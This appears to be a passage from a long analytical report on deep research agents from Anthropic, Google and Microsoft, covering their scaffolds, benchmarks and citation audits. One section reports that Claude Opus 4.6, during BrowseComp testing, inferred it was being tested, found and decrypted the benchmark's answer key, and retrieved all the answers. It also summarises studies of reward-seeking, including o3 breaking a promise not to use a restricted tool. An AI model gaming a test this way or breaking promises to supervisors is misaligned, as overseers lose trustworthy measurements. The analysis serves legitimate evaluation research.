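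These experiments show that small open models can get better results from training alone or from a change of scaffold alone. They do not show how much of OpenAI's lead over Hugging Face came from training. The SFR results also do not show how much each change contributes on its own, because Nguyen and colleagues did not publish a score for a model trained in the usual scaffold.

That missing score could considerably change how we interpret QwQ-32B's results on FRAMES. If training in the usual scaffold also produced 72%, training would add 14 points there and the special scaffold would be unnecessary. If it produced 62%, the gains from training and from the special scaffold would add up, and a developer who removed the special scaffold after training would lose ten points.

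## Anthropic and Google: trained models inside written procedures

Commercial developers also put trained models inside written procedures, though they rarely publish experiments that separate the effect of the training from that of the procedure. Anthropic published one of the fuller accounts of such a system, *How we built our multi-agent research system*, in June 2025. The post describes the Research feature, which lets Claude search the web, a user's Google Workspace and other connected services. A lead agent plans the work and starts subagents to search in parallel.

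Anthropic calls this an orchestrator-worker pattern, which it had classed as a workflow six months earlier in *Building effective agents*. In the newer post, Anthropic treats Research as a system of agents and argues that developers "can't hardcode a fixed path" for exploring complex topics. Both labels are partly right, because the stages come in a fixed order but Claude decides what to search for, how many subagents to use and when it has found enough.

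Anthropic does not mention training Claude specially for this feature. Its engineers improved the system mainly by rewriting prompts.

### From the query to the citations

In one test, Anthropic asked its research system for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. For a question like this, the lead agent makes a plan and saves it to a separate memory, because the system cuts off a conversation that grows beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan might otherwise be lost. The lead agent then divides the question into tasks for subagents. Each subagent searches, evaluates the results, searches again and returns its findings.

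Once all the subagents in the group have finished, the lead agent combines their findings and decides whether to start more. When it has enough information, the system passes everything to a citation agent, which goes through the documents and the report to find where each citation belongs. The user then receives the finished report.

| Stage | Fixed in the software | Requested in prompts | Chosen by Claude |
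|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | One lead agent handles each query | Match the effort to the question | The research strategy |
| Delegating | The lead agent waits for each group of subagents | Give each subagent an objective, an output format, suggested sources and clear boundaries | The number of subagents and their tasks |
| Searching | The available tools, retries after errors, and regular checkpoints | Start with short, broad queries and favour good sources | The queries, the pages to open and when to stop |
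| Citing | A separate citation agent runs after the research | Not described | Where each citation belongs |

Anthropic does not sort the parts this way itself, so the "fixed in the software" column is partly an inference from the post.

The prompts include guidelines on effort. Simple fact-finding needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison might need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, or 20 to 60 calls in all. Complex research might use more than ten subagents. These numbers are advice to the model, and the post mentions no code that stops the lead agent from exceeding them. Anthropic also set "explicit guardrails" to keep agents from spiralling out of control, but the post doesn't explain whether code or prompts enforce them. A developer could use the guidelines to estimate the cost of a comparison but not to calculate a maximum, which the settings in Zhang's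 and LangChain's programs make possible.

### What the extra tokens buy

On Anthropic's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is presumably a relative gain, but Anthropic gives neither score. If the maximum score is 100, the single agent scored at most about 52.6, since a higher score would put the group above 100. Both scores could also be much lower, such as 20 for the single agent and 38 for the group.

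The gain requires many more tokens. Anthropic's agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic concludes that the multi-agent design makes economic sense only for valuable tasks.

In Anthropic's analysis of performance on BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance on its own. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work among agents. Anthropic argues that dividing the work makes it possible to use more tokens, because each subagent has its own context window (the text a model can hold at once). That is plausible, but Anthropic reports no test in which a single agent and a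 group had the same token budget. It also doesn't explain whether the variance was between questions, runs or versions of the system. Upgrading to Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget of Sonnet 3.7 did.

The board-member question suits this design because the companies can be researched separately. Anthropic warns that multi-agent systems are a poor fit for tasks with many dependencies between agents. The EMNLP question from OpenAI's training is closer to that kind of task.

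### Small edits and unexplained failures

Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query or searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. Short instructions from the lead agent also caused problems. When it asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the 2021 shortage of chips for cars while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Human testers noticed that the agents preferred websites written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs. Anthropic added advice about source quality to the prompts, which helped.

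Anthropic's staff could read these prompts but could not reliably predict what an edit would do, because small changes to the lead agent "can unpredictably change how subagents behave". Runs also differed when the prompts were identical. One agent might search three sources and another ten, and both might reach the right answer. Anthropic therefore used a judge model to score the result for accuracy, citations, completeness and source quality, and to assess whether the agent had used its tools sensibly, rather than comparing each run with a prescribed sequence of steps.

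Scores did not show why agents failed. Users complained that agents were missing obvious information, and the engineers could not tell whether the cause was a bad query, a poor choice of source or a broken tool. They could diagnose these failures systematically only after they added full tracing to the live product. Anthropic also monitors patterns in the agents' decisions and interactions but, to protect privacy, not the contents of individual conversations. From these patterns, engineers can learn that subagents often duplicate work, but not that a particular report misread a page. The post presents tracing as a tool for Anthropic's engineers and does not mention giving users access to it.

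Updates add another source of variation. Agents may be in the middle of a run when Anthropic changes the system, so Anthropic moves traffic gradually to the new version and keeps the old one running. The system may therefore use different prompts or code for two people who ask the same question on the same day. An auditor trying to reproduce a run would need to know which version produced it.

### Surveys that call the design "auditable"

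Shi and colleagues present Anthropic's system as a model of "structured, auditable interactions". Their survey describes a central registry of tools, an "evidence ledger" in which agents record where their information came from, and a final step that links claims to sources "programmatically". Anthropic's post mentions none of these and never calls the system auditable. The survey also describes an explicit research budget with quotas for each agent, but the post presents the numbers as guidelines in a prompt. Someone who read only the survey could reasonably think that code stops a subagent when it reaches its quota.

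*Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026), another survey, follows Anthropic's account more closely but presents it as the general architecture of deep research agents. It also renames the citation agent "ReviewAgent" and says, in wording almost unchanged from Anthropic's, that this agent "ensures all claims are properly attributed to their sources".

The step Anthropic describes does less than promised. A model looks for the places in the documents and the report where citations belong. Anthropic does not explain what happens to a sentence that no document supports, and the model can match a sentence to the wrong passage. Deciding whether a source supports a claim is hard even for models trained to do it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, reports that such models level off at about 80% on AttributionBench, a test of this skill.

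The fixed order of stages can guarantee that a citation agent processes every report, but not that the citations are right. The step is still useful because the citation agent receives the documents themselves, unlike the final model in Tongyi's Heavy Mode.

### Google's agent and the model underneath

Google trained its model for research. In *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, Haas and Basu Mallick (2025) announced an agent for developers built on Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's leading general-purpose model. They say the agent can navigate complex information because of "multi-step reinforcement learning for search", and that Google also trained it to invent fewer facts and write better reports. The announcement does not describe the training questions, the reward or the grader.

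Outsiders have had to guess at even the basic design of Google's product. *ReportBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests agents on academic surveys, inferred that an earlier version was probably a multi-agent workflow or pipeline, based on the plan and reasoning steps shown in its web interface. About two months earlier, the survey *Deep Research Agents* (2025) had described the product as a single agent improved by reinforcement learning.

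The December agent scored 46.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, 66.1% on DeepSearchQA and 59.2% on BrowseComp. Google created DeepSearchQA and released it on the same day as the agent. It has 900 handcrafted tasks in 17 fields that require an agent to find a complete set of answers through a chain of dependent steps.

In Google's results, the agent "slightly outperforms" ordinary Gemini 3 Pro with web search, according to The Decoder's *Google opens updated Deep Research Agent to developers with new API*. GPT-5 Pro, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 59.5% on BrowseComp, narrowly ahead of the agent. Two months later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches AI research agents powered by Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), that model scored 85.9% on BrowseComp, more than 25 points above its predecessor and almost 27 above the December agent.

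A new base model therefore made far more difference than whatever Google had added to the old one. Training for search may still have helped, because Google may have included more of it in the general training of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In April 2026, Google replaced the December agent with two agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Deep Research is faster, while Deep Research Max uses more computation to search and refine its report. LLM Reference's *Gemini Deep Research Max Preview*, citing Google's chart, lists Max's DeepSearchQA score as 93.3%. That is 27 points higher than the December agent's score, but Google changed both the model and the amount of work it does.

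Google's comparison with its rivals needs more caution. The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents* notes that Google left out GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI's strongest search model, and gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a lower BrowseComp score than the 84% Anthropic reports. The Decoder suggests the score difference may come from testing the models through a plain API rather than in each company's own scaffold.

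In mid-October, the April agents were still the newest that Google offered developers, according to its changelog (Google, 2026). Google released a more capable general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 13 October without announcing a research agent based on it.

An agent can keep its name while its model changes. Google launched the December agent, "deep-research-pro-preview-12-2025", on Gemini 3 Pro. In March 2026 it shut that model down for developers and redirected requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro. By late April, Google's model page for the December agent listed Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it still dated the latest update to December 2025. Developers who kept the same agent name in their code to avoid changes apparently still got a new model.

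### Does an approved plan bind the agent?

Google calls plan review for developers "collaborative planning" and leaves it off by default. Its developer guide, *Gemini Deep Research Agent*, gives an example in which a developer asks about Google's AI chips with the planning setting turned on, and the agent returns a plan instead of a report. The developer can ask for changes, such as more on competitors' hardware and less on history, and the agent returns a new plan. To approve the plan, the developer turns the setting off and sends a message such as "Plan looks good!", and the research starts.

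This lets the user stop an unsuitable project before paying for it. But the setting, rather than any written approval, starts the research, and Google treats omitting the setting as approval. A program that asked for one more change but omitted the setting would start the research by mistake.

The plan is text in a conversation. Google advertised the feature as "granular control over the investigation's scope", but the guide describes no software that compares the agent's searches with the plan, blocks searches outside it or reports the parts the agent skipped. Google may have trained the agent to follow plans closely, or may run checks it has not described, but it promises neither in its public documentation.

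Experiments with other agents suggest that text alone is a weak constraint. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), three open models wrote plans for web, coding and household tasks and then carried them out in a ReAct loop. A run counted as keeping its plan if the agent completed every checkable step in order, even if it did other things in between. Between 12% and 68% of runs met this standard, depending on the model and the type of task. Agents kept to longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, a test of using websites, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept to 39% of plans with four or five steps but 10% of those with eight to ten.

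The researchers also built versions in which the model chose one of four types of plan and code enforced the plan's structure. The success rate rose from 48% to 92% on household tasks and from 36% to 44% on coding tasks. Following a plan explains only part of the improvement, because the type that worked best on household tasks tried several plans and kept the best result.

*From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs by coding agents. Without a plan, the agents fell back on routines learned in training, which were often incomplete or unsuitable. A standard plan helped, and periodically reminding the agent of it reduced violations. But agents given a poor plan did worse than agents given none.

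Neither study tested Gemini or long research reports, so the percentages do not apply to Google's agent. But the second study suggests that a user who knows little about a subject could use the feature to replace a good plan with a worse one.

Other controls are firmer because they do not depend on how the agent interprets written instructions. Developers can specify which tools the agent may use. Someone who wants a report based only on a company's own files could write that in the plan, but it would be safer to enable only file search, so that the agent cannot search the web. Google also stops every run after 60 minutes.

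Google estimates that a typical Deep Research task uses about 80 searches and costs $1 to $3, and that a demanding Max task uses up to about 160 searches and costs $3 to $7. A task can exceed these estimates because the agent decides how much to search and read.

The controls also depend on where a customer runs the agent. Google Cloud's guide for business customers, *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent*, gives the same agent name but a time limit of 120 minutes. The Google Cloud service accepts only one message per task, so a customer cannot go back and forth with the agent to revise and approve a plan.

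It is also difficult to check afterwards whether the agent followed its plan. According to the developer guide, the live feed may contain only the final result unless the developer turns on summaries of the agent's reasoning. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), a study of leaked benchmark answers, found that Google's agent revealed the addresses of the pages it visited and summaries of what it retrieved, but little about how it searched. Tongyi's open agent supplied its queries, pages and reasoning. A user of Google's agent could notice that it listed no page on a planned topic, but could not easily tell whether it had searched for that topic and found nothing or had never searched for it.

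### Microsoft's second opinion

Microsoft uses its written procedure to make one company's model check another's work. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026) describes Critique, a feature of the deep research agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. One model plans the research, searches and writes a draft. A second model then examines the draft's sources, completeness and evidence, and writes an improved version. According to Microsoft's support page, OpenAI's GPT writes the draft and Anthropic's Claude reviews it. Critique is the default when Anthropic's models are enabled, but it is available only to customers in Microsoft's early-access programme.

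Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks based on real use, running each task five times. Critique beat the best system in the original DRACO paper, Perplexity's agent with Claude Opus 4.6, by 7.0 points or 13.88%, which implies scores of about 57 and 50. Because those two systems differ in many ways, Microsoft's comparison with its own single-model Researcher is more informative about the review step. In that comparison, Critique raised scores for breadth and depth by 3.33 points, for presentation by 3.04 and for factual accuracy by 2.58. GPT-5.2 graded the reports using rubrics, and Critique's reviewer also works from a rubric, so some of the gain may come from edits that suit this kind of grading.

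The procedure ensures that a second model, trained by a different company, reviews the draft. This protects against one model's particular errors better than asking the same model to check itself. Microsoft also promises "strict evidence grounding enforcement", with reliable sources and precise citations for every key claim. But a model does the enforcing, and Microsoft does not explain in the announcement whether that model opens the cited pages or judges from the draft. Claude also rewrites the report after reviewing it, and Microsoft describes no further check, so a mistake that Claude introduces in the rewrite could go straight to the user.

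In a second feature, Council, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a complete report independently, and a third model summarises where they agree and disagree. The user can read both reports and can therefore find disagreements that the summary misses. Agreement between the reports doesn't guarantee accuracy, because both models may have relied on the same mistaken web page.

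## Claude and the BrowseComp answer key: an unplanned strategy

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Ai2 have all reported results on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 short-answer questions that OpenAI released in 2025. InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025) reports that SimpleQA, an older test of factual questions, had become too easy for models with a fast browsing tool. An agent may visit tens or even hundreds of websites to answer one BrowseComp question.

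According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the people who wrote the questions had to make each one hard to solve and its answer easy to verify. OpenAI's researchers then confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of deep research could not solve them. The EMNLP question is hard in the same way, because checking a title takes a minute but finding it can mean searching six years of conference papers.

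*What Is BrowseComp?* (Wells, 2026) reports an early accuracy of 1.9% with browsing tools alone, while OpenAI's deep research answered about half the questions correctly. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was scoring about 84%.

Short answers are easy to grade, but they also let an agent with the answer list respond correctly without any research skill. The answers are on the public web in encrypted form, which should at least keep an agent from reading them by accident.

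### What Claude did

While Anthropic was testing Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, the model found and decrypted this list. According to The Decoder, the run began as an ordinary search. The model then inferred that the question might be part of a test, identified the test, found the encrypted answers and wrote a program to decrypt them. When one of its tools could not process the file, it found another copy. It ended up with all 1,266 answers, although the question required only one.

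Anthropic corrected its published scores on 6 March 2026, after an improved detection program found what the company calls "unintended solutions". The changelogs in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 and in the card that Anthropic published for another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, give the numbers:

| Model and set-up | Cases found | Share of 1,266 questions | Score before | Score after |
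|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 3 more | 0.24% | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | 0.87% | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 9 more | 0.71% | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | 0.87% | 82.62% | 82.07% |

The counts of unintended solutions include runs in which an agent stumbled on a leaked answer during a normal search as well as runs in which it deliberately went after the answer key, and the changelogs don't separate the two. Opus's reported multi-agent rate is more than three times its single-agent rate, but the real difference could be smaller because the single-agent figures leave out any cases that Anthropic's first detection program had already caught.

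Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 multi-agent questions. Opus still answered eight correctly and Sonnet answered five, so the models often didn't need the shortcut. For the single-agent runs, Anthropic marked the answers wrong.

Anthropic could not have detected this from the scores alone, because an answer taken from the answer key looks the same as one found through research. It had to search the records of the runs, and its first program for doing so missed some cases. The same thing happened with Humanity's Last Exam, where a better program found three more instances of cheating, which lowered Opus's score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

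### Why testing might not have revealed it

Anthropic could have described much of a multi-agent run in advance. The lead agent had no tools of its own and could only start subagents, which could search, open pages and run code. The lead agent had a total limit of one million tokens, and each subagent could hold 200,000 tokens in context at once. Claude got the answers using only these permitted actions, but it combined them in a surprising way that no instruction or script called for and that served the stated goal of finding the answer.

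A trial on a sample of questions could easily have missed the behaviour. If every question carries the same risk, a tester who runs 100 questions at a rate of 0.87% has a 42% chance of seeing no cases (0.9913¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.42). At 0.24%, that chance rises to 79%, and the tester would need about 1,260 questions, practically the whole benchmark, for a 95% chance of seeing one. But the risk is probably concentrated in the hardest questions, where ordinary searching fails for longest, so a trial on easy questions would be even more likely to miss the behaviour.

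It is also hard to predict from these runs how agents will behave in ordinary use, because a customer's question normally has no answer key. If somebody has already published the answer, finding it is good research, so training an agent to avoid published answers would make it worse at its job.

### Could a script have done the same?

A strict script could not have carried out the whole plan. David Zhang's program, for example, can run searches and extract findings, and the model could conceivably write a follow-up question about where the puzzle came from. But the code has no step for running a program the model has written, so the encrypted list would have been useless. A script offers no protection if one of its steps is a subagent that runs its own loop with a code tool, because that subagent could carry out the plan even if code fixed the order of the larger steps.

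Any system that searches the open web, scripted or not, can still come across an answer in plain text, like the leaked GAIA answers that led OpenAI to block several sites.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* measured the problem on six medical benchmarks, mainly with Tongyi's agent. The researchers distinguished search results that pointed to a benchmark, pages that contained the question without its answer, and pages that contained both. Only pages with both helped the agent consistently. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, Tongyi's agent found such a page for nearly a quarter of the questions. It had the right answer at 19% of the steps where one appeared, and at 79% of the steps immediately after. The jump is somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers counted a step as wrong if the agent had not yet proposed an answer.

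The effect on overall scores is smaller. The study's main estimate is that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. But the agent found an explicit answer for only three of those 149 questions, which could account for about two points at most. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. It scored 99% on them, but it scored 97% with web search turned off, so the leaks can't have added much.

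### Limits that might have stopped it

Removing the code tool would almost certainly have prevented the decryption. It would also have made Claude a worse researcher, since Anthropic credits code, along with better handling of long runs, for much of Opus 4.6's improvement at search. A less drastic option is to cut off the code tool's internet access, as OpenAI did with the Python tool in its original deep research. That might not have been enough, because an agent could open the encrypted text in its browser and decrypt it with the offline code tool.

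Blocking websites works only for the copies someone has listed. Anthropic added to its BrowseComp blocklist after finding the leaks, but Claude had already looked for a second copy when the first was unusable. A list of permitted sites is safer because unknown copies are off limits by default, and OpenAI has offered ChatGPT users this option since February 2026. Its protection still depends on which sites are permitted. Valyu, a commercial research agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the MedQA sample, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a benchmark made from PubMed articles.

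A tighter token limit would have ended some runs before Claude turned to the benchmark itself. It would also cut short legitimate searches, because Anthropic found that raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens noticeably improved single-agent results on very hard questions.

The most dependable fix for a benchmark is to take the agent off the live web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues) argues for a fixed collection of documents, mainly because changing search results make comparisons between agents unfair and hard to repeat. An agent can't find the answer key in such a collection unless someone put it there. The same is true of the stored web pages that Ai2 used to train DR Tulu 2. But a product that has to research current events can't work this way.

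### Was it misalignment?

In the system card, Anthropic calls the program that found the cases a "cheating detection pipeline" but calls the cases themselves "unintended solutions", which suggests a flaw in the test as much as in the model. In the March changelog, it revised the scores but listed no change to the alignment assessment, where it had described Opus 4.6 as well aligned overall, though at times too willing to take risky actions without permission when coding or using a computer. In the system card, at least, Anthropic treats the episode as a measurement problem.

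There is a reasonable case for that view, because the model answered the question correctly using tools it was free to use. The counterargument is that once the model had concluded it was taking a test, it had enough information to infer that the testers did not want it to copy the answers.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses models that pursue whatever scores well in training, including reward-seekers, which care only about the reward for their current actions. It considers these models easier to defend against than classic schemers, which hide long-term goals of their own, but also more likely to appear. It warns that much more capable versions would pose an "enormous loss-of-control risk". This concern applies to Opus 4.6 only if the model was pursuing a score. A single run can't establish that, because Claude would have looked for the right answer whether it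 was trying to help the person asking or to please the grader.

### Testing whether a model sides with its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two motives. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Telling a model in a prompt what the grader wants is a poor test, because the model may recognise the trap and behave accordingly. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

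gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A − rate of style A when the grader prefers B

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of about zero, and a model that sides with the grader has a positive one.

They applied this to saved intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew as reinforcement learning went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Preferences between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

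They also tested honesty. In one exercise, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the striking result is the drop to 9%.

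Cheating does not prove that a model is seeking reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can cheat out of narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult software tests, without ever considering a grader. Something similar could explain Claude's behaviour. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers strengthens persistence, and a persistent agent might try the answer key only because everything else had failed.

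The o3 result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a course project, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

### Why varied training might favour it

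One possible reason for the difference between models is the range of tasks in their training. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simple mathematical model. Suppose training has 10,000 attempts spread evenly over five kinds of task. A habit that works on only one kind gets 2,000 chances to earn reward, while reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader will reward, gets all 10,000. With 100 kinds of task, the narrow habit gets only 100 chances and reward-seeking still gets 10,000. Reward-seeking can therefore become dominant even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough. In the model, the boundary is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic plot, so each tenfold drop in the initial frequency of reward-seeking can be offset by multiplying the variety by the same factor.

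Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Neither Højmark's group nor van der Weij's studied a deep research product. OpenAI's original deep research started from an early version of o3, but the experiments used coding and honesty tasks, and the versions tested had no safety training. Anthropic says in the system card that it trained Opus 4.6 with reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback. It doesn't explain there how it rewarded web research, so nobody outside the company can trace the BrowseComp episode to a particular reward.

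The prediction about variety is still awkward for developers of research agents, because variety also makes the agents more useful, as it did for DR Tulu 2. The two published stages of Ai2's first DR Tulu would be a good test for the side effect. Researchers could give each the same invented documents about its grader and see whether the gap grows.

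## Audits of reports: how often claims and citations fail

Unlike the short answers on BrowseComp, the reports people usually ask for contain dozens of claims, and some can be wrong while the rest are right. Auditors therefore split reports into single statements and check each one. Most of the systems they tested date from 2025, and OpenAI has since withdrawn some of the models involved.

### Do the sources support the statements?

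*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine search and deep research products. The results describe the products as of 27 August 2025. Specialists in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed 135 of the questions. The other 168 were about public debates and could take one side for granted, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

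A model, GPT-5 by default, split each answer into statements and marked the ones relevant to the question. Other software fetched the text of every source the product listed. A judge model then decided whether each source supported each statement, making about 80,000 decisions in total.

In the researchers' example of the scoring, an answer has six relevant statements and five sources. One statement has no supporting source, so the unsupported rate is 1/6. Four of the answer's seven citations point to a source that supports the statement, so the citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%.

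| Deep research product, August 2025 | Statements per report | Relevant statements no listed source supports | Citation accuracy | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 142 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| You.com | 53 | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Gemini | 24 | 53.6% | 50.3% | 80.1% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37 | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity | 30 | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% |

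OpenAI's deep research product did best by a wide margin, but its reports were so long that each still contained about 15 unsupported statements. The researchers call the product GPT-5 deep research, though it apparently still ran on o3 and o4-mini at the time. With ordinary web search, 58.9% of GPT-5's relevant statements were unsupported. Because the two products probably used different underlying models, the gap between them does not measure what the research training or scaffold added.

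The lower rows need more caution. The judge considered only 12.4% of Gemini's statements relevant, so Gemini's unsupported rate is based on about three statements per report. The paper's text also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, ten points below the figure in its table. Perplexity's numbers are hard to reconcile. It gave about six citations per report, and 58% of them were accurate, yet almost none of its relevant statements had a supporting source. This is possible only if Perplexity attached nearly all its accurate citations to statements the judge considered irrelevant.

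The judge's decisions also matched human ones imperfectly, with a correlation of 0.62 on 100 checks that people repeated by hand. About 15% of the web addresses returned an error, often because of a paywall. The researchers left those sources out, so a statement supported only by one of them could count as unsupported.

Other audits give very different figures for the same products. Du and colleagues found that 90% of Perplexity's citations passed their check. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* applied the same check to longer versions of the same tasks and reported 5%. It also reported 29 supported citations per task for Perplexity, which at 5% accuracy would mean more than 500 citations in each report. A fault in how the software extracted citations seems more likely than such a large drop in quality. A single published citation rate is therefore weak evidence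 about a product, although no audit has found a product whose citations are all sound.

### Planning, searching, reading or writing

Comparing a finished report with its sources can't show why a statement lacks support. The agent may have planned badly, missed the right page, misread it, or invented the claim while writing.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, by a team at the Chinese phone maker OPPO, sorts such causes into a taxonomy of 14 types called DEFT. Specialists first created a benchmark called FINDER by rewriting the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench to make them stricter and adding 419 checklist items. The team then used five models from different companies to examine about 1,000 reports and propose failure types. Three experts labelled samples of up to 54 runs, discussed their disagreements and refined the definitions.

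Writing accounted for 38.8% of the failures, retrieval for 33.1%, and reasoning, which includes planning, for 28.1%. The most common single type, at 19%, was invented content that looked professional, such as methods or references that did not exist. Gathering too little information was second, at 16.3%. Failing to cross-check facts accounted for 8.7%, and sticking to a rigid plan for 5.6%.

These are shares of failures, so they do not mean that 19% of claims were false. The team calls the most common type "strategic content fabrication", but nobody can tell from a report whether an agent had a strategy. Assigning failures to stages is also partly guesswork, because a report with thin evidence looks the same whether the agent never searched or found a good page and ignored it. Fabrication and poor retrieval often occurred together, which suggests that some of the writing failures began at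 an earlier stage. Four experts classified reports from two of the agents and agreed well with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that did the same classification (Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement).

An auditor needs the agent's trajectory to locate errors more precisely. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial agents and an open-source one from Salesforce. The commercial products supplied no convenient logs, so the researchers rebuilt each run from what the web interface displayed. They split each run into planned actions and claims, then used software to check each claim against the pages the agent had retrieved. They counted a claim as misattributed if the cited page did not support it but another retrieved page did, and as fabricated if no retrieved page supported it.

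| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Ignored evidence (0 to 1) | Neglected requirements | Actions built on an earlier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | not visible | not visible |
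| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 28.5% | 0.9% |

The first two columns show faults in summarising and writing. The third shows a fault in reading, and is highest when an agent skips large groups of highly relevant passages and uses less relevant ones instead. Neglected requirements, such as "full-time" in a request to find jobs, are a planning fault. The test does not cover search engine faults.

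Most of the agents were weak at reading. They drew heavily on what they found early in a run and much less on later pages, even when the later pages were better. They also favoured repeated information. Among the most relevant quarter of the material, they ignored 84% of the small groups of similar passages and 74% of the large ones. A fact that appears on only one good page is therefore more likely to be left out than one that many pages repeat.

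The percentages are too high to describe ordinary use because Zhan and colleagues built the test from 75 questions on which two other agents had made the most errors, plus 25 that have no answer. A true claim could also count as fabricated if the web interface failed to show the page it came from. The claim checker scored 95.2% on FEVER and 87.3% on a harder set of scientific claims. Two people also labelled about 8,800 items across 20 trajectories, but the researchers used those labels to improve their software, so the software's final agreement with them is not an independent test.

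### Confidence and refusal

Errors do less harm if the agent warns the reader about doubtful claims. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are correct. When OpenAI launched deep research, it admitted that the agent often failed to convey uncertainty.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used a looser measure. A model rated how confident each answer to a debate question sounded, from 1 to 5, and one-sided answers rated 5 counted as overconfident. The deep research products were overconfident on fewer than 20% of debate questions. Copilot's rate was zero, although 94.8% of its answers presented only one side, so cautious wording evidently doesn't guarantee that a report covers both sides.

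Zhan and colleagues instead tested refusals, using 25 answerable questions and 25 that they had altered so that no answer could satisfy every condition. They ran each question twice and gave credit if either run was right.

| Agent | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions correctly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 12% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 28% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 32% |
| Qwen | 0% | 72% |
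| Grok | 24% | 8% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% |

Salesforce's agent had the best overall score, 40%, although it answered no questions correctly. A program that refused every question would have scored 50%. The test is more useful for showing that Gemini never recognised an unanswerable question. Each column covers only 25 questions, so one question changes that column's score by four percentage points, and the smaller differences mean little.

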